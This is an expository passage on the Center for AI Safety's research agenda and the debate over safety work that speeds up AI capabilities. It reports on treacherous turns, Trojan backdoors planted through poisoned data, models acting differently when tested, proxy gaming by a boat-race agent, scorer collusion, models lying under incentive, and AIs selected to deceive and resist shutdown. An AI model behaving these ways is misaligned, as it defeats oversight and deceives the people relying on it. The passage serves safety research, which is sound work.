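In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks connected this to extinction. A powerful system that malfunctioned in a novel situation might keep operating and competently pursue the wrong goal. He doubted that AI would be highly reliable even by the time it was superhuman in important respects. He pointed out that researchers still had no model that could reliably read unusual handwritten digits, although they had solved the task for typical ones long ago.

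The other problem in this area is adversarial robustness, which concerns someone who is trying to make the model fail. Most researchers studied a narrow version of it. An attacker starts with an input, such as a photograph, and looks for a change δ that makes the model misclassify it, subject to

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Each δᵢ is the change to one pixel, ε is the limit on the combined size of the changes, and *p* determines how they are combined. With *p* = 2, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance. As *p* goes to infinity, only the largest change counts, so the attacker may alter every pixel by up to ε. A common limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change most people would barely notice.

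The definition gives researchers a clearly defined problem and a way to score solutions. But Hendrycks and colleagues thought the field had concentrated on it too much, because real attackers have no reason to obey it. Malware can get past a detector without resembling a harmless program. Someone uploading a pirated film can rotate or distort the picture in ways the designers of the copyright filter never considered. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" therefore asked for defences against attacks that people can plainly see and attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance. It also suggested that defenders sometimes assume a weaker attacker, who can query a model but not look inside it.

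Hendrycks's link between adversarial robustness and extinction concerns AI systems that developers may use to score other systems' behaviour in place of human judgment. The system being scored is then under pressure to find the scorer's mistakes, much as an attacker searches for a misleading image. Woodside and Hendrycks hoped that if the scorer were hard enough to fool, the easiest way to get a high score would be to do what people wanted.

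Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, later made a similar case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They worried most about weaknesses in the helper systems that developers use to align a main system, since errors there can affect what the main system learns. They were less worried about a main system that was aligned but exploitable, especially if it could repair itself. They acknowledged that even superintelligent systems might never become robust, which would leave the world volatile.

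One objection was that defences for images had not transferred well to text, and another was that robust models were usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Woodside and Hendrycks also recorded the more drastic objection that two sufficiently intelligent systems might collude, in which case it would not matter how hard the scorer was to fool.

### Monitoring: what is the model doing?

When an anomaly detector flags something unusual, a person can step in or the system can fall back on a cautious routine. Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind places like nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, where operators avoid most disasters partly by noticing small oddities early. Detectors for neural networks were far from that standard, and some could not reliably tell that an image of pure random noise was unusual.

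"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called for detectors that catch nearly every hazard and raise few false alarms, because people who hear too many false alarms stop responding. This is hard when hazards are rare. If 100 of a million inputs are hazards, a detector that catches 99% of the hazards and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless inputs will catch 99 hazards and raise 9,999 false alarms.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
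|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. An operator would have to investigate about a hundred alarms to find one hazard, and might well give up first. For even half of the alarms to be real, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate about a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggested, among other things, developing detectors that could sort harmless anomalies from dangerous ones and help explain where an anomaly came from. Hendrycks and Woodside went further in their 2022 post, suggesting that detectors could continually scan hospitals for signs of an engineered pathogen. One objection they recorded was that a warning is useless if the system is already unstoppable by the time the warning comes. Their case depends on dangerous systems first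 doing something odd on a small scale.

#### Calibration

People overseeing a model also need to know when to trust it. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated model forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Neural networks tended to be overconfident.

Researchers measure this by grouping forecasts by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its success rate. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts at 70%, of which 65 come true, and 100 at 90%, of which 75 come true. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15. Each group has half of the forecasts, so:

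calibration error = ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.15 = 0.10

On average, the model's stated confidence differs from its actual accuracy by ten percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the harder task was to keep this error low on inputs unlike the training data. They also suggested teaching models to express uncertainty in sentences, for example by giving an event one probability if another event happens and a different probability if it does not.

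An oil and gas engineer who took the course that Hendrycks later built on the same four areas questioned whether calibration was a safety problem. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the engineer objected that better calibration seemed to make models better forecasters, and so more powerful. The example above shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. Of the 200 events, 140 came true, so a forecaster who said "70%" every time would have had a calibration error of zero with no idea which events would happen. Woodside and Hendrycks advised against using the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, as the main measure because it mixes calibration with accuracy.

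"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argued indirectly that calibration is relevant to extinction. If the dials in a chemical plant are unreliable, the staff learn to ignore them, even when a dial shows a real danger. The paper also said that a system standing in for human values should be properly unsure about ethics, so that another system would be less likely to pursue a dubious ideal to its limit.

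#### Honesty

Language models in 2021 explained their answers fluently, but the explanations were often made up and changed if someone asked again. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested testing whether a model contradicts itself, because it can't believe two incompatible answers.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called a model honest if it asserts only what it believes, even if it is wrong. This makes honesty a separate goal from accuracy, which developers already had commercial reasons to pursue. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks described honesty as a way to avoid many treacherous turns, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak or under observation, then acts against people once they can no longer stop it. Operators could ask an honest system what it was planning.

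Woodside and Hendrycks acknowledged that there was little research on model honesty in 2022. Researchers mostly got models to lie in contrived situations, and the tools for detecting the lies were fragile. They also worried that strongly selecting for models that were both powerful and honest might produce models that sought power without knowing it, and so would not disclose it.

#### Trojans and unexpected abilities

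A face recognition system with a Trojan might work normally until someone wearing a certain piece of jewellery walks up, and then open the door. An attacker can plant a Trojan by altering the model directly or by slipping examples into its training data. Tampering with the data was becoming easier because developers were collecting text, code and pictures from the open web, where anyone can post. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a contest in which some researchers would hide Trojans and others would try to find them, and CAIS ran one in 2022.

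Hendrycks cared about Trojans mainly because they resemble treacherous turns. Larsen and Lifland explained the similarity in their 2022 survey of alignment groups, writing that perhaps 300 training examples out of 3 million produce drastically different behaviour while the model otherwise looks normal. A person plants a Trojan, however, whereas a treacherous turn would come from the system's own goals. Woodside and Hendrycks acknowledged that real hidden behaviour might look quite different from a planted Trojan inside a model, so that a good Trojan detector would miss it.

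Models can have hidden abilities that nobody planted. Larger versions of GPT-3 could do arithmetic, although nobody had specifically taught them to. Users of one image generator found that its pictures improved markedly when they added "generated by Unreal Engine", a reference to a video game tool, to their requests. Hendrycks and colleagues asked large research groups to screen models for dangerous abilities with a growing set of tests, which could check whether a model would run malicious code or write convincing falsehoods. They also suggested hiding known abilities in models to check that the screening worked.

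"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" warned that some systems might behave differently when tested. It cited simulated organisms that had evolved to "play dead" while an experimenter measured them, and Volkswagen cars built to evade emissions tests. It said an advanced AI might do something similar without malice, because deceiving people is an effective way to win their approval.

### Alignment: choosing goals and pursuing them

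Hendrycks and colleagues began this part of the paper by arguing that even if engineers could give an AI system exactly the goals they wanted, the company that owned it might choose goals that served shareholders at the public's expense. They gave the example of tobacco firms that had lied about smoking, then turned to five technical problems.

Value learning means getting a model to represent what people care about. Clicks and viewing time are easier to measure than wellbeing, so systems tend to maximise clicks. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggested that researchers try to make recommender systems serve their users' wellbeing instead. Hendrycks commented in the Alignment Newsletter that people have trouble understanding even their own values. He thought a powerful optimiser would have to understand human values better than people do, though nobody knew how much better.

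The next problem in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" was translating values into action. The paper observed that sociopaths can understand morality without acting on it. It proposed using a model's moral knowledge to steer an agent away from harmful choices as it works towards its reward. Woodside and Hendrycks later described this as an artificial conscience.

Under this heading, Hendrycks and colleagues also included an existing worry in the alignment community, that training might produce a system with a goal different from the one in the training procedure. Alignment researchers call this mesa-optimisation or inner optimisation. The paper introduced it through a maxim about organisations, "intrasystem goals come first", which describes how a department set up to serve a company starts to serve itself. Hendrycks explained in the newsletter that they expected this framing to convince more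 people. It was probably too early for experiments on the problem in any case. Woodside and Hendrycks left it off their main list in 2022 because they thought AI would have to become more capable before researchers could make progress.

#### Proxy gaming

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" illustrated proxy gaming with an old and possibly untrue story about a governor of Delhi who paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. It also gave a better-documented example from machine learning, in which OpenAI trained an agent on a boat racing game and rewarded it for points. The agent got a high score without ever finishing the race, while going the wrong way, catching fire and crashing into other boats.

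"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed that developers regularly search reward models for loopholes of this kind. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks's whole explanation of why proxy gaming might threaten human survival was the word "Obvious." He presumably meant that no one can write down everything people value, so any goal a developer gives a machine will be a proxy. A stronger optimiser will find more of the places where the proxy and the real goal differ.

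#### Value clarification and side effects

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also asked researchers to work on value clarification. People's moral views change, and an AI system that faithfully served the values of 2021 might entrench the mistakes in them. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted AI that could do moral philosophy at an expert level, and suggested starting with a system that could score well in a philosophy olympiad. Hendrycks feared that people would permanently lock in bad values. He also thought that a moral catastrophe might already be happening unnoticed, and that humanity might copy it "across the cosmos".

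In 2022 Woodside and Hendrycks said that nobody was working on it and gave it their lowest rating for tractability. They listed several reasons for scepticism, including that a sufficiently intelligent system would become good at philosophy anyway and that nobody would trust moral progress from a machine.

The last alignment problem, unintended consequences, concerns harm that neither the designer nor the system was aiming for. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" compares it to climate change, which engineers caused unintentionally while modernising the world. The paper suggests building agents that prefer actions they can easily reverse. Hendrycks said only that this should help stop models from accidentally working against human values. By 2022, he and Woodside had found that the available methods for encouraging reversibility rewarded agents for keeping their options open, and an agent that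 maximises its options may also seek power.

### Systemic safety: hackers and leaders

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" included cyberdefence because AI systems run on ordinary computers. Someone who breaks into those computers could take control of even a perfectly aligned system, or steal one too dangerous to release. Hendrycks and colleagues also expected AI to make hacking cheaper and open it to people with little skill, though they called the severity of this risk speculative. They asked researchers to build models that detect intruders and repair insecure code, and to favour tools that are clearly defensive.

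In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks wrote that the spread of powerful stolen models might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. He and Woodside added that cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure could push great powers towards war, and that countries at war would be more willing to build dangerous AI. Each step of that argument could fail. They reported one critic's view that powerful AI would be about equally dangerous in anyone's hands, so keeping it from thieves would achieve little.

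The remaining problem is informed decision-making. Nuclear weapons worked reliably during the Cold War, but misunderstandings between governments nearly led to their use. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that leaders in a future crisis might make equally rash decisions about AI. They proposed AI systems that forecast political events and others that point out considerations a leader has overlooked. They suggested testing a forecasting system by giving it only the information available before a historical turning point and checking whether it predicts what happened.

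"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" noted that a forecasting tool could make people overconfident. Woodside and Hendrycks returned to this risk in 2022, citing the writer Nassim Taleb's view that relying on forecasts leaves people more exposed to extreme events. They called forecasting a tentative research area and wanted researchers to drop it if the work turned out to make AI more capable in general.

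### What belonged on the list?

Hendrycks reported in the Alignment Newsletter that some well-informed researchers who saw drafts considered certain alignment problems unimportant, while others thought the same problems were the most critical of all. He and his co-authors responded by including most of what people suggested. This made the paper broad, but a newcomer could not learn from the main text which problems mattered most. They put their ratings of importance, neglect and tractability in an appendix and called them a rough sketch.

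Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had co-written an earlier research agenda, had already given one of the central topics much lower scores. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he rated work on robustness to unfamiliar inputs 1 out of 10 for its helpfulness to human survival, though he called his scores entirely subjective. He also expected the area to be barely neglected by 2030, which would leave little for another researcher to add. Hendrycks and his co-authors agreed that many researchers already worked on adversarial robustness, but they identified neglected problems within it, such as defence against attacks that nobody has anticipated.

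The engineer who reviewed the course found the four categories fuzzy. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the engineer asked whether getting a model's goals to carry over reliably from training to the real world counts as robustness or alignment. The engineer also could not see how cyberdefence helped to give AI human values. Woodside replied that preventing attackers from stealing or taking over a model is a real barrier against harm, which answers the complaint about cyberdefence but not the one about fuzzy categories. The boundaries do shift. In 2022 Woodside and Hendrycks listed honesty under alignment instead of monitoring, and admitted in a footnote that lie detection fitted better under monitoring.

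Many of the methods in the course came from image recognition, and the engineer doubted that rotating pictures of cats would help align an advanced AI. Woodside agreed, but thought such work could show what more general robustness would require.

Woodside and Hendrycks also changed which problems were on the list. They made power-averseness, or avoiding gaining more power than a model needs, its own area; the 2021 paper had mentioned power-seeking in only one sentence. They removed proxy gaming, which they said was "not clearly an area in its own right" because it seemed to combine several other problems. But by early 2023, Hendrycks was building benchmarks for it.

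In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside also added transparency, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model. Hendrycks and his co-authors had deliberately avoided a general call for it in 2021, preferring narrower tasks such as detecting Trojans. He and Woodside rated transparency highly for importance but as low as possible for neglect and tractability. They noted that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had spent tens of millions of dollars on it without solid results, that it had no agreed measure of progress, and that people can't explain most of their own thinking either.

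"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" mentioned cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together and with people, only in passing. Woodside and Hendrycks covered it fully in 2022, partly because a group of cooperating systems might be able to restrain a single dangerous one. They said few researchers worked on it. A reader replied that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone, and asked whether any of that work counted.

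## How did its own research try to improve safety without speeding up AI?

A researcher can raise a model's score on many of the agenda's problems by making the model smarter. A better image classifier is usually also better at noticing strange images, and a model that knows more makes fewer false statements. Hendrycks and Woodside saw this as a danger for a field that wanted thousands of recruits. If those recruits raised safety scores by whatever means worked, they might speed up development of the systems they were trying to guard against.

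Hendrycks and his co-authors called this side effect a capabilities externality. "Capabilities" here means general abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficient learning, not specialised uses such as climate modelling. In the fourth post of Pragmatic AI Safety, Hendrycks and Woodside asked safety researchers to avoid these externalities as far as possible and to show by measurement that they had.

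Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, of the University of Illinois, presented the same rule to ML researchers in June 2022, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. CAIS was then two months old, and they listed only their universities as affiliations. They thanked Woodside and Zhang for comments.

### Beating the trend

Under the rule, researchers measure how much a method improves a safety score and how it affects a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games. The method passes if it improves safety more than general progress alone would have. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that more cautious researchers aim for almost no effect on general ability.

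They illustrated this with anomaly detection. They plotted image classifiers' skill at spotting anomalies against their accuracy on ImageNet. They measured this skill by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Random guessing scores 50%. The more accurate classifiers tended to be better detectors, so the points lay near a rising line. Methods that made a classifier more accurate just moved it along the line, but other methods lifted it above the line.

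Hendrycks and Woodside also extended the trend line to a perfect classifier, which would have an AUROC of only about 88%. The trend may not stay linear, but if it did, general progress alone would never produce a reliable detector.

As an invented example with simpler numbers, suppose that safety scores usually rise by 1.5 points for every point of general ability. Method A adds 10 safety points and no ability, while Method B adds 12 safety points and 8 points of ability.

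gain beyond the trend = change in safety − 1.5 × change in ability

| Method | Change in safety | Change in ability | Expected from the trend | Gain beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 12 | 0 |

Method B would rank first on a leaderboard that showed only safety. By the rule it has contributed nothing, because any method that raised general ability by 8 points would have raised safety by the same 12. But if safety usually rose by only 1 point per point of ability, B would be 4 points above the trend. A researcher therefore needs enough models to estimate the trend with some confidence, and a sensible measure of general ability.

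General progress sometimes makes models safer. In 2019, Hendrycks had published papers showing that pretraining, which means first training a model on a large, general dataset, made image classifiers more robust and better at estimating their own uncertainty. Other researchers had developed pretraining to make models more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika concluded that safety researchers could leave such improvements to other researchers.

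They also thought that some popular safety goals were partly capability goals. A truthful model, for example, needs accurate beliefs, suitable confidence in them and a habit of reporting what it believes. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advised safety researchers to work on the other two.

Hendrycks and Mazeika made a similar complaint about learning human preferences. People who rate a model's summaries or computer code prefer the work of a smarter model, so a system trained on their ratings becomes more useful in general. Translation and advertising companies had been collecting such ratings for years. Hendrycks and Mazeika preferred to model things that people value for their own sake, such as friendship and knowledge, along with moral considerations such as duties and promises. A model of these contains much less information about how to do ordinary tasks.

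### Hazard analysis and x-risk sheets

Much of *X-Risk Analysis* comes from hazard analysis, the methods engineers use to keep chemical plants and aircraft safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika took the agenda's formula (risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability) and divided it by people's ability to cope afterwards. People can recover from most accidents, but if they lost control of a very powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the formula would give an infinite risk.

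They also borrowed a way of counting reliability from the mathematician Terence Tao. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of "nines" is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and a system that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times rarer. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were a constant 1% a year, humanity would last about 100 years on average; at 0.1%, it would last about 1,000. Most industries reach a point where more reliability isn't worth paying for. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought there was no such point for a failure that could happen only once.

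In the fourth post, Hendrycks and Woodside responded to people who wanted a guarantee of safety. They criticised what they called asymptotic reasoning, which starts from an unlimited superintelligence and rejects any defence it could break. They pointed out that computer security experts rarely have perfect defences, and instead combine several imperfect ones to make an attack not worth carrying out. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that this would not restrain a system far more intelligent than everything around it, so their approach depends on never letting a system get that far ahead.

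In the paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika also borrowed safety engineers' distrust of root causes. Older methods of accident analysis trace a disaster back through a chain of events to the first one. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whose work they relied on, and others in her field had come to think that this misses a great deal. Accidents also grow out of deadline pressure, underfunded safety teams and alarms that operators have learned to ignore. Hendrycks and Mazeika concluded that safety researchers should not have to show exactly which catastrophe their work would prevent. They could instead show, for example, that it made safety features cheaper or reduced false alarms.

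That seems fair, but it makes a claim of relevance very hard to refute, because almost any work on reliability can be said to improve safety a little, if only indirectly.

The x-risk sheet was partly a check on this. It is a questionnaire of fifteen items that researchers can fill in and attach to a paper. Some items ask for a short written case, and others are boxes to tick when a possible weakness applies. They include:

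- **What's at stake?** The researcher describes a future scenario in which the work could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life.
- **Human unreliability.** Does the method depend heavily on expert supervision or on people not making mistakes?
- **Competitive pressures.** Does the method cost so much in ability or money that companies would drop it unless the law required it?
- **Red teaming.** How might the work speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
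- **General goals.** Does the work help with prediction, planning, reasoning, efficiency or any of a long list of other general abilities?

The item on competitive pressures also counts against methods that make models much less capable. Such a method might look very safe on the chart, but no company would use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika were looking for methods that left ability roughly unchanged.

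They filled in example sheets for five papers, starting with a well-known 2018 paper on adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks while it learns. The sheet has no total score, and they warned that no single answer determines whether a paper is useful. Researchers fill in the sheet for their own papers, so it works best for those already willing to look for faults in their work.

### Can anyone separate the two?

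In January 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the journalist Connie Loizos that capabilities and alignment were "almost the same thing". He said that deep learning would solve the problems of both, and that progress on each had so far helped the other. The LessWrong post *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* reproduced his remarks, and Hendrycks and Paul Christiano debated CAIS's rule in the comments. Christiano was defending some of his own work, since he had helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT.

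Christiano began by disagreeing with Altman. He was most concerned about AI systems that would try to cause harm. Systems too weak to kill anyone don't become less dangerous by getting smarter. He cared about how safe AI would be once it reached a given level of ability, and getting there faster did not help.

But he thought it would be a mistake to avoid all safety work that made AI more capable. Companies hold back from using AI for many jobs because it is unreliable. He argued that any robustness method that worked on real products would therefore make them more valuable, as would any method that stopped models from confidently saying false things.

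Hendrycks replied that a more valuable product is not necessarily a more capable one. Defences against adversarial attacks, for example, usually made a classifier slightly worse on ImageNet, and he couldn't name a leading model that owed its accuracy to transparency research. He also cited a 2022 paper as an example of honesty research with no side effects on general capabilities. In it, Collin Burns and colleagues had searched a language model's internal activity for signs of what it represents as true. If defending against attacks ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he wrote, many capabilities researchers would start working on it and safety researchers should move to something else.

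In other forum comments, Hendrycks explained what evidence would persuade him that progress was differential, meaning that it favoured safety over capability. Researchers must show that their work improves a safety measure while barely changing measures of general ability. He distrusted common sense because results in deep learning are often baffling even in hindsight, and he admitted that he still didn't know why some of his own methods worked. He applied the same test to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that had trained a language model against examples people had designed to fool it. He said he had seen no demonstration that this line of work helped safety more than capability.

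His definition is easier to measure than Christiano's, but it excludes most of the harm in his own main example. Earlier in the discussion, he had said that an OpenAI alignment team helped ChatGPT arrive far sooner through its work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 refined with human feedback. Schulman, Hendrycks's co-author on the 2021 agenda, was among InstructGPT's creators. ChatGPT then alarmed Google and drew billions of dollars into AI, mostly because it was an attractive product, and his definition doesn't count effects of that kind.

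### How much does a small acceleration matter?

Christiano wanted to weigh the two effects against each other. He suggested judging work roughly by

safety progress − *X* × acceleration of AI

where *X* is the harm done by each unit of acceleration. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one of capability than one unit of safety with none. By his formula this is right as long as *X* is less than 9. In the invented example above, if each point of ability counts as one unit of acceleration, method B is worth 12 − 8*X* and method A is worth 10. B wins only if *X* is below 0.25. Christiano might well have chosen A too, so he and Hendrycks could agree on a clear case like that one and still disagree about cases in which the safety gain is large and the side effect is small.

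He thought the side effects were usually small. He guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even adding 10% more researchers, all working directly on capabilities, would speed up progress by only about 3%, he thought, because researchers get in one another's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. He called this a rough argument that the details of a particular case could overturn.

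In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, since training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. A commenter found this hard to believe just after ChatGPT's success, most of which the commenter credited to RLHF. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. In the discussion with Hendrycks, Christiano blamed the publicity on OpenAI's decision to let anyone use ChatGPT for free. He said Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research without attracting attention.

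Another reader argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had sped up AI, unless companies would have developed RLHF without any help from the safety community, in which case his work had made no difference.

All of these estimates are guesses, because nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone without RLHF. Hendrycks and Woodside also thought that one research project in a hundred may matter more than the rest combined, in which case an average is not very informative. Christiano's figure of under 1% could be about right for ordinary safety papers but far too low for the rare one that turns into a product.

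### What would the rule forbid?

Christiano also worried that the rule would keep safety researchers from work they needed to do. A community that avoided every problem relevant to making AI useful might avoid engineering altogether, and then not know how to put an alignment method into practice when it found one. It would also miss the easy gains where safety and usefulness overlap, and he expected the ML community to make much of its progress by solving problems that people already had.

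Hendrycks and Mazeika had answered part of this objection in their paper. They thought that many neglected safety problems had few side effects, while general capabilities were not neglected. They also thought safety researchers could wait for others to build more capable models and then study them. In the fourth post, Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that safety research might one day be impossible without advancing capabilities, and that there would then be more reason to accept such advances.

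Hendrycks told Christiano he agreed that the balance between safety and capability is what ultimately matters. But he added that researchers at AI companies have strong incentives to make models better and can easily convince themselves that a particular advance will help safety later. He thought a large field would do better with the simpler aim of measurably avoiding gains in general capabilities, even if people did not always achieve it.

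This is a good reason for a strict rule, but the rule could still have serious drawbacks. Christiano's example of RLHF is still difficult to reconcile with it. A method that makes a model do what people ask is useful to anyone selling the model, and it is hard to imagine a successful alignment method that wouldn't be useful to them.

They were closer to agreeing on whether companies had to build larger models sooner to study the dangers, as some AI companies argued. Christiano found the arguments he had heard from OpenAI and Anthropic unpersuasive, because researchers could work with existing models and move on to bigger ones as they appeared.

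*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) lists several ways in which alignment work could backfire, including CAIS's concern that it might advance capabilities more than safeguards. The work might also persuade people that AI is safer than it is, so that they take fewer precautions. Or a partial improvement might leave a system in a "dangerous valley", where it is safe enough for its developer to go ahead with but not safe enough to prevent a disaster. Method A in the invented example could pass CAIS's test and still cause either of the last two problems.

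Hendrycks and Woodside recognized that safer systems are easier to sell and so might arrive sooner. They thought this effect was tiny compared with that of direct work on capabilities, and that worrying about everything that might speed up AI would rule out even talking about existential risk.

### Did the group's own studies pass?

Hendrycks and his colleagues published steadily between mid-2022 and May 2023. Most of their empirical papers introduced datasets or benchmarks, so they often had no new method to place above or below a trend line. One can still ask whether progress on these benchmarks would improve safety more than capability.

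**Forecasting.** In June 2022 Andy Zou and colleagues, including Mazeika and Hendrycks, released Autocast, a dataset of 6,707 yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions from public forecasting tournaments. The researchers paired the questions with a news archive sorted by date, so that a model could read only articles published before the date of its forecast. The 2021 agenda had proposed this test for systems that advise political leaders.

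The best model answered about 65% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with about 92% for the human participants' combined forecasts. Larger models did better, as did models with access to the news.

Autocast is a doubtful safety benchmark by the rule's standards. The x-risk sheet lists "general prediction" first among general abilities, and the easiest way to raise scores on Autocast was to use a bigger model. In 2024 a different team, which included Steinhardt, got close to the accuracy of human crowds on similar questions by giving news articles to GPT-4 and similar models. Much of that improvement came from general progress in AI.

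**Viewers' wellbeing.** In October, Mazeika, Hendrycks and others followed with *How Would the Viewer Feel?*, which presented two datasets totalling more than 60,000 videos. For the first, people reported which of 27 emotions a video made them feel, and models had to predict the mix of responses. For the second, people compared videos by how pleasant they were to watch, and a model learned to give higher scores to the more pleasant ones. The researchers found that they could adapt existing models, trained mainly to recognise actions, to both tasks.

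The aim was to give AI systems a measure closer to wellbeing than clicks or viewing time. This work fits Hendrycks's preference for modelling what people value, and the researchers used existing video models instead of building a more powerful one. But a better general video model would probably also predict feelings better, so a rising score on these datasets would not by itself show progress beyond the general improvement in video models. A company could also use such a predictor to find the videos that made people angriest.

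**Harm in text games.** Alexander Pan and colleagues, including Woodside and Hendrycks, published the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in April 2023, with CAIS named on it. Hendrycks had described the project in his talk that February. The benchmark uses text-based games, made up of 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories with more than half a million scenes. In each story, an agent picks from a list of actions and earns points for reaching certain goals.

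To score the agents' conduct, the researchers needed labels showing who was harmed, deceived or overpowered in each scene. They had GPT-4 write most of these after checking its labels against a set they had carefully made themselves. GPT-4 was more accurate on average than individual paid workers.

They then compared several agents. One was trained by reinforcement learning to collect as many points as possible, and it tended to behave worse than an agent that chose actions at random. Others were language models, which the researchers could instruct to behave morally. They also gave the point-seeking agent an "artificial conscience", a second model that flagged actions as harmful and made the agent less likely to choose them. Both measures reduced harmful behaviour but generally lowered the agents' scores. The researchers concluded that earning rewards and behaving well were somewhat in tension,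 but that agents could improve on both.

MACHIAVELLI comes closest to following the rule because it reports an agent's success and its harmfulness separately, so a developer can't do well on harmfulness merely by making the agent more successful. But points in story games are a narrow measure of general ability, and an agent could learn to avoid labelled harms in fiction without becoming safer elsewhere.

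In March 2023, Hendrycks released "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", a paper he wrote alone for CAIS. It presents an argument and no experiments. He argued that AI systems would meet the three conditions for natural selection: they would vary, traits would carry over from one generation to the next, and some variants would spread better than others. Companies and armies would copy and modify the systems that served them best in competition, and drop the others. He expected this to favour systems that took over human work, deceived people when that helped them and were hard to switch off, even if no developer wanted those traits.

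The argument is weak where it compares AI development with evolution in the wild, because developers choose which traits to keep, as dog breeders do, and breeders have produced some very docile animals. Hendrycks answered that competition would narrow developers' choices, because a firm that insisted on a safer but less effective system would lose to one that didn't. He proposed giving AI systems better motives, limiting what they could do and building institutions that reward cooperation. The paper has no quantitative results, and it is hard to see how it could have made anyone's model more capable.

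### Safetywashing

CAIS later tested the idea behind the rule on the whole field. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of ability, such as MMLU. They used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that captured as much of the variation between models as possible. It accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, and they treated it as a measure of each model's general ability. Then they checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with this measure.

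Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and about as high for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment that Hendrycks had created before CAIS existed. A company could therefore train a more capable model, report better scores on such tests and present this as safety work, which the researchers called "safetywashing". However, more capable models were not reliably better calibrated or harder to trick into giving forbidden answers, and they did not behave better on MACHIAVELLI.

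A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with ability. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit, though the problem may need less help from safety researchers because ordinary progress is already reducing it. A correlation between models also doesn't show what a particular method does. Someone could find a way to raise a TruthfulQA score without affecting ability, and the 2022 rule would count that as a success.

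In 2025 Ren and others at CAIS and Scale AI applied the lesson to honesty with a benchmark called MASK. They first asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed. Then they gave it a reason to lie, for instance by having it speak for a company with something to hide, and checked whether its statement contradicted its earlier answers. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

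## What did its machine learning safety course teach?

Hendrycks started building a course on ML safety around the end of 2021, a few months before CAIS existed. He put it online on 6 August 2022 as a CAIS project called Introduction to ML Safety. Anyone could watch the lectures and do the assignments for free.

The best-known course on AI safety at the time was AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading programme that Richard Ngo had designed and hundreds of people had taken. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z[hang] (2022) called it the best conceptual overview available. But it didn't teach experimental research on machine learning systems, and no AI safety course had the lectures, readings and assignments that a professor would need to teach it at a university. The three thought the most important gap might be that most existing material assumed readers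 who were unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI, and they couldn't take that openness for granted with ML researchers.

The center hoped its course, Introduction to ML Safety, would become the default starting point for ML researchers and for undergraduates who wanted to do experiments. The course left out research areas that did not yet involve machine learning experiments, which excluded much of the more theoretical work on alignment.

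### The syllabus

The course had seven parts. Hendrycks assumed that students already knew some deep learning, and spent the first part reviewing it.

| Part | Main topics | Programming task |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Reasons to study safety; deep learning review | Deep learning exercises |
| Hazard analysis | Components of risk; models of accidents; Black Swans | None |
| Robustness | Deliberate attacks; rare events | Implement methods from research on adversarial robustness |
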